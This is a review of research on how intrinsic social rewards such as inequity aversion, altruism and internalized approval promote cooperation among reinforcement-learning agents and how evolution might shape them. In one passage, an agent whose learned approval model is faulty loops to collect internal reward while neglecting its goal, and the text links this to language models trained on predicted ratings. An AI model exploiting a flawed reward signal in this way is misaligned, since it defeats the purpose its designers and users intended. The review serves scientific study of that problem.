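Another experiment tested pairs of agents in separate rooms, each with a button. Agents averse to being ahead sent apples to a poorer neighbour, even when the apples came out of their own supply. Agents averse to being behind pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, although this gained them no food.

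### Delaying the inner reward

Hughes and colleagues attribute the cooperation to the timing of the intrinsic reward, and they tested this by delaying it. In Cleanup they delayed the penalty for getting more reward than others, and in Harvest the penalty for getting less. The benefit disappeared in both. In Harvest, agents policed overharvesting effectively only if the penalty came at the same time as the overharvesting.

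Discounting would explain some loss, but it affects every policy in the same way. If the inner reward $I_t$ always arrives $m$ steps late, its total value over an endless run is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+m}I_t = \gamma^m\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t I_t$$

Delaying the inner reward is thus equivalent to giving it a smaller weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 20-step delay reduces the reward to 82% of its value. An agent that could work out the consequences of every policy would behave almost the same with the delay as without it.

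The test bears directly on the claim that an inner reward bridges the gap before repayment, because it helps distinguish two ways inequity aversion could promote cooperation. If it works by making equal outcomes more valuable, a short delay should do little harm. If it works by promptly signalling which actions the agent should change, even a short delay could do serious harm. Delayed penalties failed, which favours the second explanation. The result also fits de Waal's argument that a late return creates poor conditions for learning, since a late inner reward did no better.

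A delayed penalty is weaker, and it can also teach an agent the wrong lesson. If an agent in Cleanup eats for a while and has started to clean the water by the time the penalty for eating arrives, a simple learner will associate the penalty with cleaning. In Harvest, an agent that fires at a greedy neighbour closes the gap between them, but a delayed penalty continues for a time, so the agent gets no prompt relief from firing and has little reason to do it again.

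A stricter test would multiply the delayed reward by $1/\gamma^m$ to cancel the discounting. If agents still failed to cooperate, credit assignment would be the likely cause. Hughes and colleagues report no such control, so their result does not cleanly separate the effect of discounting from that of credit assignment.

They also did not vary the delay before the benefits of cooperation. If an inner reward bridges that gap, making apples grow back later should hurt ordinary learners much more than inequity-averse ones. Kölle and Lauer (2018), in *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits*, found that this kind of delay makes people cooperate less. Combining the two manipulations in artificial agents would show whether a prompt inner reward protects cooperation when repayment comes later.

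The test also provides more evidence about restraint than about generosity. The penalty reaches an agent soon after it takes an apple, but an agent that cleans gets no reward at that moment. Its cleaning reduces inequality only after apples have grown and others have eaten them. A warm glow, by contrast, would reward the act of cleaning itself. Since the agents need no repayment from anyone in particular, the experiment does not show how an inner reward would affect an exchange of favours between two individuals.

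### Exploitation and replication

In the paper's published reviews from the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer asked whether aversion to being ahead makes an agent easy to exploit. The same reviewer wanted to see how each type of agent fares in mixed groups, since evolution would favour whichever type does best. Another reviewer suspected that the results would not hold beyond the selected games.

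Hughes and colleagues concede the point about exploitation. In Cleanup, most of the group must be averse to being ahead for cooperation to succeed. Their theoretical argument helps explain why. Suppose that in the short run a defector gets $D$, a cooperator gets the smaller amount $C$, and a share $x$ of a large group cooperates. The average payoff is then $D - (D-C)x$. If a defector loses $w$ times its lead over the average, it is left with

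$$D - w(D-C)x$$

which is less than $C$ only if $wx$ is above 1. With a $w$ of 2, cooperating is better once more than half the group cooperates. With a $w$ of 1 or less it never is, a condition the paper does not mention. As in the donation game, an agent's dislike of being ahead gives it a reason to cooperate only if enough others already do.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, provide some evidence on whether the results generalise. They rebuilt the 2018 agents with a different learning algorithm, let them see the whole map, tuned them, and ran each version eight times. The table shows the group's average total reward per episode.

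| | Cleanup, 3 agents | Cleanup, 5 agents | Cleanup, 7 agents | Harvest, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 373 | 248 | 313 | 211 |
| Inequity-averse agents | 820 | 964 | 345 | −1,935 |

The Cleanup result held with three and five agents, but the advantage almost disappeared with seven. In Harvest, the agents fined each other so much that the group's total reward was far below zero. The average is very uncertain (its 95% interval is ±4,576), so a few disastrous runs may account for most of it.

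Retaliation is a plausible cause. A fined agent loses 50 points and falls far behind the others, so if it is averse to being behind, it has a strong reason to fine them too. The single punisher that succeeded in 2018 faced four agents without this aversion. But Hughes and colleagues also had some success when all five agents had it, so the difference may come from what the agents could see, the number of agents or the learning method.

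### When agents are not alike

Inequity aversion treats a difference in payoffs as a sign that someone is taking too much. That works if everyone has the same abilities and opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two prisoners, the second of whom has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Each cell gives the first prisoner's payoff and then the second's, in years lost.

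| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

When the first prisoner cooperates and the second defects, the first is the victim but still has the shorter sentence. The Fehr–Schmidt formula therefore penalises the victim for being better off.

Inequity aversion also gives the second prisoner an extra reason to defect. If both cooperate, the second is five years behind and has a utility of $-6 - 5\alpha$, where $\alpha$ measures how much this prisoner dislikes being behind. Defecting reduces the gap to two years and yields $-5 - 2\alpha$. The gain from defecting is therefore $1 + 3\alpha$, compared with 1 without inequity aversion.

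Demir and colleagues make three changes. They first rescale each agent's trace by the lowest and highest values it has reached so far:

$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

For the prisoners' payoffs, this gives each prisoner 0.67 if both cooperate. If one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets 1 and the victim 0, so the gap now correctly identifies the defector. The method also multiplies each agent's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by a number chosen for that type of agent, so that agents with more influence get larger penalties. Each agent reads the traces only of agents it can see, and gets older estimates of the rest from those agents.

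Demir and colleagues tested the result in two games, with ten runs of each version. In Coins, two agents collect red and blue coins worth 1 point each, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. In their version of Harvest, ten agents can remove each other from the map for 25 steps instead of issuing fines. They made the agents unequal by giving some 1.5 points per item and others 0.5, and adjusted the penalties in Coins to match. In separate tests, they made some agents' actions more powerful.

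With unequal rewards in Coins, ordinary learners took every coin they could and averaged returns near zero. Standard inequity aversion led to some cooperation, but less from the agent with larger rewards. With the three changes, both agents learned to take only their own coins.

In Harvest, standard inequity aversion penalised low-reward agents so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. With the corrected version, both types harvested, with less conflict between them. A related method, in which agents seek a fixed balance between their own reward and everyone else's, had led low-reward agents to target high-reward ones. The correction stopped this too.

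These results are good evidence that raw equality can be a harmful target, but they do not show which of the three changes matters, because Demir and colleagues did not test them separately. They also set the multipliers by hand, between 4 and 13.5 in Coins and between 4 and 6 in Harvest. Rescaling may require larger weights anyway, because the gap between two agents can no longer exceed 1.

Worryingly, rescaling can also make an exploited agent look well off. An agent that others have always exploited has a low maximum, so a slightly better moment than usual can give it a score near 1, like that of a rich agent at its peak. Whether that counts as fair depends on why the agents differ, which the traces don't show.

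### Combining fairness with altruism

Equality has another weakness as a goal, since a group can be equal because everyone has nothing. Wei and colleagues, who released their paper in July 2026, add concern for the other agent's payoff. For two agents with positive returns, their formula is

$$u = \left(s\,R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-s)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $s$ is the weight on the agent's own return. When $\rho$ is 1, the formula is ordinary payoff sharing, and lower values penalise inequality more. The Cleanup experiments used an $s$ of 0.3 and a $\rho$ of 0.2. With these settings, returns of 10 each are worth 10, while 15 for the agent and 5 for the other are worth only 7.1. The reverse, 5 for the agent and 15 for the other, is worth 11.1, so these agents prefer it to an equal split. They still value their own return, since 0 for the agent and 20 for the other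 are worth only 3.4.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Harvest and in a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. They ran Cleanup ten times with each method and counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode.

| What the agents learn from | Cleanup runs in which both cleaned | Group reward per step in Cleanup | Group reward per step in Harvest |
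|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| The group's average reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

The gap was smaller with the normal cleaning beam. Both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the combined reward and in three of ten with inequity aversion.

In Harvest, inequity-averse agents did worse than selfish ones. The selfish pair also had the most equal rewards, scoring 0.99 out of 1, because both agents stripped the map at about the same rate. When agents overharvest equally, inequity aversion gives them no signal to stop. These figures come from a single random seed, but this reasoning does not depend on them.

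When Wei and colleagues varied the two settings separately in Cleanup, more altruism increased the amount of cleaning, while more fairness spread the work and the apples more evenly without increasing the total work. In Harvest, altruism prevented overharvesting and fairness made little difference. Agents with both preferences also rarely punished anyone, which avoids losing reward to fines but might leave them defenceless against free-riders. The comparisons with other methods do not test this, because both agents in each pair had the same preferences.

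### Judging others without seeing their rewards

All these methods give each agent information about the others' rewards. A programmer can supply this information in a simulation, but people cannot see how rewarding an experience is for someone else. Mohamed and colleagues have each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. The agent then applies the same model to another agent's observations and actions, in effect estimating what it would have earned in the other's place. The agent still needs access to the others' observations and actions during training.

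They also changed what the agents compare. A trace counts only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks worse off than it is, because apples will soon grow for it. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead. When Mohamed and colleagues made the penalty for being ahead strong, agents that could see the true rewards stopped eating. The new method adds an estimate of each agent's future rewards to its trace, which removes most of this false difference.

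In Cleanup with five agents, the new method raised the group's total from 964 to 1,353 apples and the poorest agent's share from 96 to 252. All five agents ate and cleaned about equally. Agents that shared each other's true payoffs collected 1,530 apples in total, but their poorest member got nothing. Most of the improvement came from the look-ahead, since the total was about half as large without it.

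The look-ahead also removes some of the simplicity that made inequity aversion attractive. A penalty based on past rewards doesn't require the agent to predict what cleaning will bring, whereas the new comparison depends on the accuracy of that prediction, which can be badly wrong.

When Mohamed and colleagues restricted each agent's view to the 15 by 15 window used in 2018, memoryless agents using the new method collected no apples in Cleanup. They still estimated each other's current rewards accurately, but their forecasts were inaccurate because each agent now had to judge another's prospects from an unfamiliar part of the map. Agents that saw the true rewards also collected no apples with the look-ahead, but collected 573 without it.

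## Where the intrinsic reward comes from

Inequity-averse agents clean the water because a programmer penalised them for unequal payoffs. If people and animals have a reward that makes them give things up for others, something other than a programmer must have produced and maintained it. Natural selection is the obvious candidate, but in the simplest case it selects against such a reward.

### Why selection usually favours selfish rewards

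Suppose a large population plays the donation game in random pairs, with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$. Some agents inherit an intrinsic reward of 1.5 for helping, so they always help. The others have no such reward and never help. Nobody can tell the two types apart, and fitter agents leave more offspring. If a share $q$ of the population helps, the average fitness of each type is

$$F_{\text{helper}} = qb - c, \qquad F_{\text{selfish}} = qb$$

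Helpers and selfish agents receive help equally often, but only helpers lose fitness by giving it. When 90% of the population helps, a helper's average fitness is 1.7 and a selfish agent's is 2.7. The gap is always $c$, so helpers become rarer in every generation until none are left, even though average fitness falls from 2 to 0 as they disappear. A larger intrinsic reward wouldn't prevent this, because it adds nothing to fitness.

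The same thing happens in many other games. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, survey economists' work on which preferences survive when payoffs determine who reproduces. If the population is very large, matching is random and preferences are private, selfishness is stable against any preference that leads to different behaviour. Most explanations of unselfish rewards drop one of the last two conditions.

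### When like meets like

Helpers may meet other helpers more often than selfish agents do. Let $\sigma$ be the difference between the two types' chances of meeting a helper. Helpers then gain an extra $\sigma b$ on average, so the reward for helping spreads if

$$\sigma b > c$$

In the donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, $\sigma$ must exceed one third. Full siblings meet this condition. If a new trait is rare, a child that has it almost certainly got it from just one parent, so each sibling has a one-half chance of having it too. Children without the trait hardly ever have a sibling with it. The difference between these two probabilities, $\sigma$, is therefore one half.

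The economist Theodore Bergstrom studied games between siblings in 1995, assuming that they inherit their behaviour directly. If the trait is genetically dominant, the stable behaviour is that of an agent that gives equal weight to its actual payoff and the payoff it would get if its sibling acted the same way. Bergstrom called this "semi-Kantian", after Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow. If the trait is recessive, the agent also gives some weight to its sibling's payoff. In the donation game, siblings help in both cases if $b$ is more than twice $c$, which agrees with Hamilton's rule.

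Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, let selection act on preferences instead of behaviour. They allowed almost any preference, including altruism, spite and inequity aversion, and kept preferences private. The one that came out stable was *homo moralis*, the preference that researchers later used to fine-tune GPT-4o. It replaces Bergstrom's one half with a weight $\kappa$. If $\pi(x,y)$ is the payoff from doing $x$ when the other does $y$, its utility is

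$$u = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

The stable weight is $\kappa = \sigma$. A rare newcomer that does $x$ in a population that does $y$ meets its own kind with probability $\sigma$ and a resident otherwise, so its average payoff is the formula above with $\sigma$ in place of $\kappa$. Residents with $\kappa = \sigma$ maximise this payoff, so a newcomer that behaves differently can't do better.

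This preference differs from concern for others. Suppose two agents earn points only if one chooses A and the other B, in which case the one who chose A gets 2 points and the other gets 1. In a town where everyone always chooses A, the residents earn nothing from each other. A visitor with a $\kappa$ of 1 chooses at random, because that rule would be best if both agents followed it. A resident who meets this visitor gets 1 point on average. A selfish visitor chooses B to earn a point, which gives the resident 2.

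The model also suggests why selection might favour a stronger reward for helping one's own group. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, a business school class has 100 students, a teacher changes the values of 40 of them, and half of all business partnerships form within a class. A student with the new values then has about a 20% chance of getting a partner who shares them ($0.5 \times 39/99$). With a $\sigma$ of 0.2, helping would not spread in the donation game. But if students can recognise their classmates and treat them differently, $\sigma$ is 39/99, or about 0.39, within the class and 0 between classes, so the stable agent helps only classmates.

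This depends on new values starting in one group. Once every class has the same mix of values, classmates are no more likely than strangers to share an agent's values, so the advantage disappears.

### When others know what you value

Rewards for helping can also spread under random matching if partners know about them and respond. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that the outcome depends on whether one party's effort makes the other's more or less worthwhile. In their model, which appeared in a journal in 1998, two parties choose efforts $x$ and $y$. With a constant of 10, the first party earns

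$$(10 - x)\,x + s\,x\,y$$

When $s$ is positive, each party gains more from its own effort if the other works harder. In the notation of payoff sharing, the stable weight on the other's payoff is $\lambda = s/(2-s)$, which is one third when $s = 0.5$. The table compares an altruist with this weight to a selfish agent.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's effort | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 6.67 | 44.4 |
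| Altruist | Selfish | 7.27 | 44.6 |
| Selfish | Altruist | 6.82 | 46.5 |
| Altruist | Altruist | 7.50 | 46.9 |

The altruist does slightly better than a selfish agent would, whichever partner it has. It works harder than is good for it, but a selfish partner that knows this also works harder, out of self-interest, and the altruist gains more from that than it loses. If the selfish partner did not know about the altruism, it would not work harder, and the altruist would get only 44.1.

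When $s$ is negative, the stable weight is negative too. Bester and Güth did not allow for spite, but *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* notes that later work extended their model to include it.

Being a known altruist brings no benefit in a single donation game, because a selfish partner saves $c$ by refusing to help, whatever the altruist does. Agents with an intrinsic reward for mutual help can do better, as in a similar example in Alger and Weibull's survey. Suppose some agents get an intrinsic reward of 2 whenever both parties help. Helping each other is then worth 4 to them, more than the 3 from exploiting a helper. If they can recognise one another, they can help their own kind, for a fitness of 2, and refuse everyone else, for a fitness of 0. Selfish agents always get a fitness of 0.

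Deception is the obvious weakness, because a selfish agent that passed for one of them would get a payoff of 3. Alger and Weibull mention the suggestion that blushing and uncontrollable anger are honest signals because they are hard to fake. They also point out that economists had not yet worked out how selection might produce warm glow or inequity aversion.

### Letting evolution set the reward

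In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) tried to evolve an intrinsic reward for agents in the five-player versions of Cleanup and Harvest. As in Singh and colleagues' optimal-reward framework, fast learning runs inside a slower process of selection. Each agent learns a policy from its total reward while its intrinsic reward function stays fixed. Selection then copies the more successful reward functions, with small random changes.

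The population had 50 policies, which played in groups of five for 1,000 steps at a time, in 500 parallel games. A small neural network calculated each agent's intrinsic reward from five numbers, one per player:

$$u_i = v_1\max(0,\,w_1\!\cdot\! f_i + b_1) + v_2\max(0,\,w_2\!\cdot\! f_i + b_2)$$

The list $f_i$ holds the five numbers, with the agent's own first. Each of the two hidden units takes a weighted sum of these numbers with weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Evolution changed all these weights and constants, including the $v$'s that determine how much each unit counts.

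In the backward-looking version, the five numbers were fading reward totals like those in Hughes and colleagues' experiments. The totals kept 97.5% of their value at each step, so an apple's contribution halved in about 27 steps. In the forward-looking version, the numbers were each player's own estimate of its future extrinsic reward.

Fitness was an agent's total extrinsic reward per game, averaged over many games. Agents did not compete until they had trained for 4 million steps. Unlike in biological inheritance, agents also inherited what earlier policies had learned.

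Wang and colleagues compared random matching with assortative matching, which grouped agents of similar cooperativeness. In Cleanup, they ranked each agent by how much it had cleaned in the previous game. In Harvest, they ranked an agent as more cooperative the further its return fell below the group's average. The Harvest measure is crude because an agent that harvests badly or gets fined also ranks as cooperative.

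They also compared giving each player its own reward network with giving all five players the same one. Each shared network came from a separate population and was paired with different policies in each game. They selected policies by their individual returns, but shared networks by the group's total return.

If selection depended on one player's return, a network that made its player clean would lose to one that made its player eat the resulting apples. When all five players have the same network, it cannot score well by making one player exploit another, because the exploited player's loss also lowers the network's score. The players' average return is one fifth of the group's total, so ranking networks by either number would give the same order. The change in outcome therefore comes from sharing the network. Sharing is the extreme case in which like always meets like, so $\sigma$ is 1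 for the reward network.

Scoring each policy on its own performance means that a policy that contributes little isn't rewarded for its companions' work. Constantly changing the companions also keeps a reward network from becoming useful only with particular policies.

The table shows the group's results with the backward-looking version.

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
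| None | Random | 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better than 0 | No better than 400 |
| One for each agent | Random | No better than 0 | Moderately above 400 |
| One for each agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by all five | Random | About as high as with assortative matching | About as high as with assortative matching |

A group scores 400 in Harvest if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The shared networks performed about as well as the hand-written inequity aversion reward from 2018.

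Assortative matching made no difference without a reward network, probably because the benefit came too late for the agents to learn from. An agent that cleans gets better companions in its next game, but it learns only from rewards within the current one. Selection operates over many games, so it can favour a network that rewards cleaning immediately. Wang and colleagues describe this as evolution condensing the group's long-term success into a signal that agents can learn from in the short term.

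Shared forward-looking networks did better than no network, but were less stable and generally worse than shared backward-looking ones. Agents had to learn to predict their own future rewards before the network could use those predictions. In Harvest, agents with forward-looking networks also fined each other more and shared the apples less equally than those with backward-looking networks.

### What the evolved networks rewarded

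The best networks differed between the two worlds. In Cleanup, one of the two final weights ended up close to zero, leaving a single active unit. Wang and colleagues interpret this as simply finding other agents' rewards rewarding, which amounts to payoff sharing. The weights on the five players' totals were also positive. A single unit adds these totals and cannot compare them, so it cannot express inequity aversion. Evolution thus reached a level of cooperation similar to that of Hughes and colleagues without inequity aversion.

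In Harvest, the final weights were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network had to reward others' success but also discourage them from taking too many apples. A network like this can do both. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one unit adds a point for every apple the group has recently eaten, and the other subtracts two points for every apple beyond ten. The intrinsic reward then rises to 10 at ten apples, falls to 5 at fifteen and reaches zero at twenty, which would encourage agents to eat apples but not to strip the map of them.

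These experiments are good evidence that selection can find a useful social reward without a designer choosing its weights. They are weaker evidence about how such a reward first spreads in nature, because the designers still decided who would play with whom or gave everyone in a group the same reward network. With shared networks, no agent with a selfish network could join a cooperative group and exploit it.

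Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared network could represent a cultural norm, which spreads when groups that follow it do well. That is plausible for people, but it assumes that newcomers adopt the norm.

Wang and colleagues let every agent know the others' true rewards, and suggested that later work add noise or even deception. Mohamed and colleagues took a step in that direction by having agents estimate those rewards, but the agents' penalty was hand-written.

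### Learning a reward from a caregiver

A person can also acquire values during a single lifetime. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have transmitted norms since early in human history by acting as reward and punishment. But a habit that depends on approval should fade when nobody is there to approve. The toddlers in Warneken and Tomasello's experiment who had received praise kept helping after it stopped, so a theory based on social reinforcement has to explain what replaces the praise.

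Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) propose in *Value Internalization* that children learn to predict their caregiver's approval and then use the prediction as a reward. They tested this with an agent on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent lost 0.045 in reward for each step forward and received 0.4 from a simulated caregiver when it reached a green square. Nothing else was rewarding. They removed the caregiver after 6,000 episodes.

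An ordinary learner then quickly stopped going to the square. This was the correct response to its rewards, since moving still carried a penalty and no longer brought any benefit.

The other learner had a second network, trained on the caregiver's past rewards, that predicted how much approval each action would get. Its total reward was

$$U = R_{\text{extrinsic}} + P\,R_{\text{caregiver}} + (1-P)\,R_{\text{internal}}$$

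where $P$ is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when it is absent. This agent went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal reward also helped the agent learn new tasks. After training with one obstacle on the grid, it practised with five obstacles and no caregiver. It did better than a copy that had stopped learning, and its results did not differ significantly from those of an agent that still received the caregiver's rewards. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that predicting whether one action will earn approval is easier than planning a whole route. An agent can therefore recognise a good outcome in an unfamiliar place before it knows how to get there.

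In the test most relevant to altruism, a boulder blocked another agent's path to the square. The learner could move it, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when the other agent arrived. After the caregiver left, the ordinary learner stopped helping, but the learner with the internal reward kept helping, even on new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this behavior to warm glow, but it is closer to pure altruism in Andreoni's sense because the reward depended on the other agent's success. They warn that a caregiver who approved of moving the boulder might teach the agent to value moving boulders for its own sake.

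The method can fail if the caregiver leaves too early. With one twelfth of the usual training data, the agent earned more and more internal reward while reaching the square less often. It had learned to move in loops, to which its faulty reward network gave high reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that companies train language models in a similar way, using a network that predicts people's ratings, so the same kind of error can arise there.

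The experiments show how a habit that disadvantages the learner can outlast the approval that created it. They don't explain why a learner should care about approval in the first place, because the formula just adds the caregiver's reward to the learner's own. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that internalising values is useful to a learner that can't plan far enough ahead to discover them for itself. A tendency to internalise values could then benefit the learner overall, even if some of those values benefit only other people.

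### Are sympathy and approval built in?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks people are born with circuits that make others' feelings rewarding (*Social drives 1*, 2025). His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into parts that learn from experience and parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose wiring the genes specify. The genetically specified parts produce the basic rewards, such as food being good and pain being bad. Byrnes proposes that one circuit in these parts produces four kinds of social reward, depending on how a person sees someone else and whether the other person is thinking about them.

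| How the person sees the other | The other is not thinking about the person | The other is thinking about the person |
|---|---|---|
| As a friend | Sympathy: the other's happiness is rewarding | Approval: being liked or admired is rewarding |
| As an enemy | Schadenfreude: the other's suffering is rewarding | Provocation: picking a fight is rewarding |

The main argument for an innate source of altruism is that people soon lose a learned desire once it stops leading to reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent keeps its learned desire to help because its reward network learns only from the period when the caregiver was present. If the network had kept learning afterwards, it would have started to predict no approval, because helping no longer led to any.

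An innate reward must also work when the other person is out of sight. Byrnes compares this to the fear of spiders. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people would learn to feel safe by closing their eyes, so the brain must be able to produce the same signal when they merely believe a spider is nearby. Similarly, thinking about a distant friend's relief could be rewarding at the moment of helping, long before any news of it arrives.

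Byrnes accepts that sympathy gives people a reason to look away from suffering, or to see the sufferer as unimportant or as an enemy. In this account, the pleasure of imagining that others would admire their compassion often stops them. Approval would also explain why people feel better than usual after helping, since if they felt only sympathy, helping would just relieve their distress. This fits the finding that the striatum responds more strongly to giving when others are watching.

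A commenter on the post raised several counterexamples: people feel guilty about things nobody will ever discover, gratitude feels more like a debt than a wish to be liked, and soldiers sometimes feel compassion for wounded enemies. Byrnes replied that someone can be sure of not being found out and still have a gut feeling that they might be, and that people can switch rapidly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy. The commenter found the answers reasonable but objected that Byrnes seemed to be "adding more gears" to the model. Byrnes acknowledged that much of the reply was early, low-confidence speculation.

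That objection is serious because the theory can fit very different results. If people help less in private, the lack of an audience's approval could explain it, and if they help just as much, they may be imagining an audience. Byrnes doubts that psychological experiments could settle the question, since most outcomes would be easy to explain either way. The neurons proposed to make up the circuit are also still hypothetical.

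## Agents that learn from the repayment itself

An intrinsic reward for helping gives an agent a reason to help even if no one returns the favour. Other researchers have left that reward out, or made it depend on repayment, and tried to build agents that can discover that help is repaid or get others to repay it. Such an agent needs to observe different things depending on who repays it and when.

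### Repayment in the next round

The easiest case is a repeated donation game, in which the same partner can return a favour one round later. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out when self-interested Q-learners keep cooperating in this game. Each agent sees only what both agents did in the previous round. A pair of strategies is stable if, after every possible previous round, each agent does strictly better by following its strategy than by taking the other action. This includes rounds that occur only because agents sometimes explore at random.

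Tit-for-tat fails this test. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting from then on. When $\gamma$ is above $c/b$, the victim would do better to forgive, so it learns to help every time. Other agents can then easily exploit it.

Win-stay, lose-shift is a more robust strategy. An agent using it cooperates if both parties did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, someone who defects against it gets 3 instead of 2, then 0 instead of 2 in the next round, so defecting lowers their total discounted reward if $\gamma$ is above one half. In simulations, ordinary Q-learners found this strategy even though mutual defection is also stable. A simple learner with no intrinsic reward can therefore learn to cooperate when repayment is delayed by one round, as long as it remembers that round.

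Because agents learn from a limited number of rounds at a time, their estimates fluctuate randomly, which helps them escape from defection. The fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so they are ten times as large in an agent that updates after every 4 rounds as in one that updates after every 400. In a one-shot stag hunt, agents with smaller samples switched to cooperation sooner.

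Repayment can also come through the environment. In another of Geng and colleagues' games, helping gives the recipient more in a productive environment than in a degraded one, and any defection degrades the environment for the next round. If helping takes 1 from the helper and gives the recipient 3 in the productive state and 1.5 in the degraded one, agents keep helping in both states when $\gamma$ is above two thirds. They need to see only the state of the environment, not what their partner did.

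However, simulated agents can cooperate without having learned about repayment. Geng and colleagues found that Q-learners can cooperate most of the time even in a one-shot donation game, where nobody repays anything. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, this can happen if the agents start with optimistic estimates and explore less than 42% of the time. Geng and colleagues attribute this cooperation to biased estimates that more exploration would correct.

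### Returning influence

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, gave agents an intrinsic reward for repaying others. These agents, called Reciprocators, estimate how much a partner's action raised or lowered their own expected return, compared with what the partner usually does. They estimate their own influence on the partner in the same way and keep a running balance:

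$$B_t = B_{t-1} + I_t^{\text{partner}} - I_t^{\text{own}}$$

The intrinsic reward at each step is the previous balance multiplied by the Reciprocator's own influence, $B_{t-1} \times I_t^{\text{own}}$. A positive balance means the Reciprocator owes its partner, so it gets a reward for helping, but if the balance is negative, it gets a reward for doing harm.

Suppose both parties usually help half the time in the donation game, and only immediate payoffs count. A favour worth 3 then has an influence of 1.5, and a refusal has an influence of −1.5. If the partner helps while the Reciprocator refuses, the balance rises to 3. In the next round, the Reciprocator gets an intrinsic reward, before any weighting, of 4.5 for helping and −4.5 for refusing, which easily outweighs the cost of 1 for helping.

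The Reciprocator repays soon after the favour. Its partner can be an ordinary selfish learner, which gradually learns that it does better after helping. The Reciprocator itself benefits only as the partner learns, over many episodes, so the intrinsic reward again substitutes for a benefit that comes too late to learn from.

Two ordinary learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma averaged −1.98, where each player scores −2 if both always defect and −1 if both always cooperate. When an ordinary learner played a Reciprocator, the learner averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03. Zhou and colleagues also tested MFOS, a method that learns to influence opponents by practising against them over thousands of training runs. MFOS averaged −0.65 against an ordinary learner, which averaged −1.88, but only −0.98 against a Reciprocator, which averaged −1.06. In Coins, two Reciprocators learned to leave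 each other's coins alone and earned about 8 points each per 32 steps. An earlier method that models how its opponent learns earned about 2.

To keep these accounts, a Reciprocator must see the whole state of the game and everyone's actions and rewards. Mohamed and colleagues relax the need to see everyone's rewards with a "standing ledger", which infers other agents' outcomes from the agent's own rewards.

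The method also has trouble with reliable partners. Influence measures departures from habit, so help that the Reciprocator fully expects registers as zero influence. Kong and colleagues' gifts have the same problem. When an ordinary learner became predictably cooperative, the Reciprocator's intrinsic reward faded and it began to exploit the learner. The learner then defected more, which restored the intrinsic reward, and the cycle repeated.

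### Paying others to help

A beneficiary can also repay a helper immediately. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let each agent give rewards to others for what they have just done. The smallest version of one of their tests, the Escape Room, has two agents and a door. One agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point of reward, so that the other can leave and collect 10. If the agent that leaves gave the other 2 points for pulling the lever, both would be better off.

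Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely discovers this, because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often several episodes later. Until then, the payer sees only the expense. Yang and colleagues' agents instead work out the effect in two steps:

$$\frac{\partial J_{\text{payer}}}{\partial\,\text{payment}} = \frac{\partial\,\text{policy}_{\text{recipient}}}{\partial\,\text{payment}} \times \frac{\partial J_{\text{payer}}}{\partial\,\text{policy}_{\text{recipient}}}$$

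Here $J_{\text{payer}}$ is the payer's expected return from the game. The first factor is how much the payment changes what the recipient learns to do, and the second is how much that change benefits the payer. The payer lets the recipient learn from one episode, plays another with the updated recipient, and then adjusts its payments, allowing for their cost. The payer needs to know or estimate how the recipient learns and what the recipient sees, does and earns.

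In the Escape Room, groups of two and three agents reached totals close to the maximum, which is 9 for two agents and 8 for three. Agents whose ordinary actions included rewarding others succeeded only in some runs. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected far more than inequity-averse agents.

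The cleaner no longer faces a delay, because it is rewarded as it cleans. The payer has taken over the credit assignment problem, which it can solve only because it has a model of how the cleaner learns. As with Kong and colleagues' gifts, though, the cleaner's fitness stays low unless the payments count as having real value.

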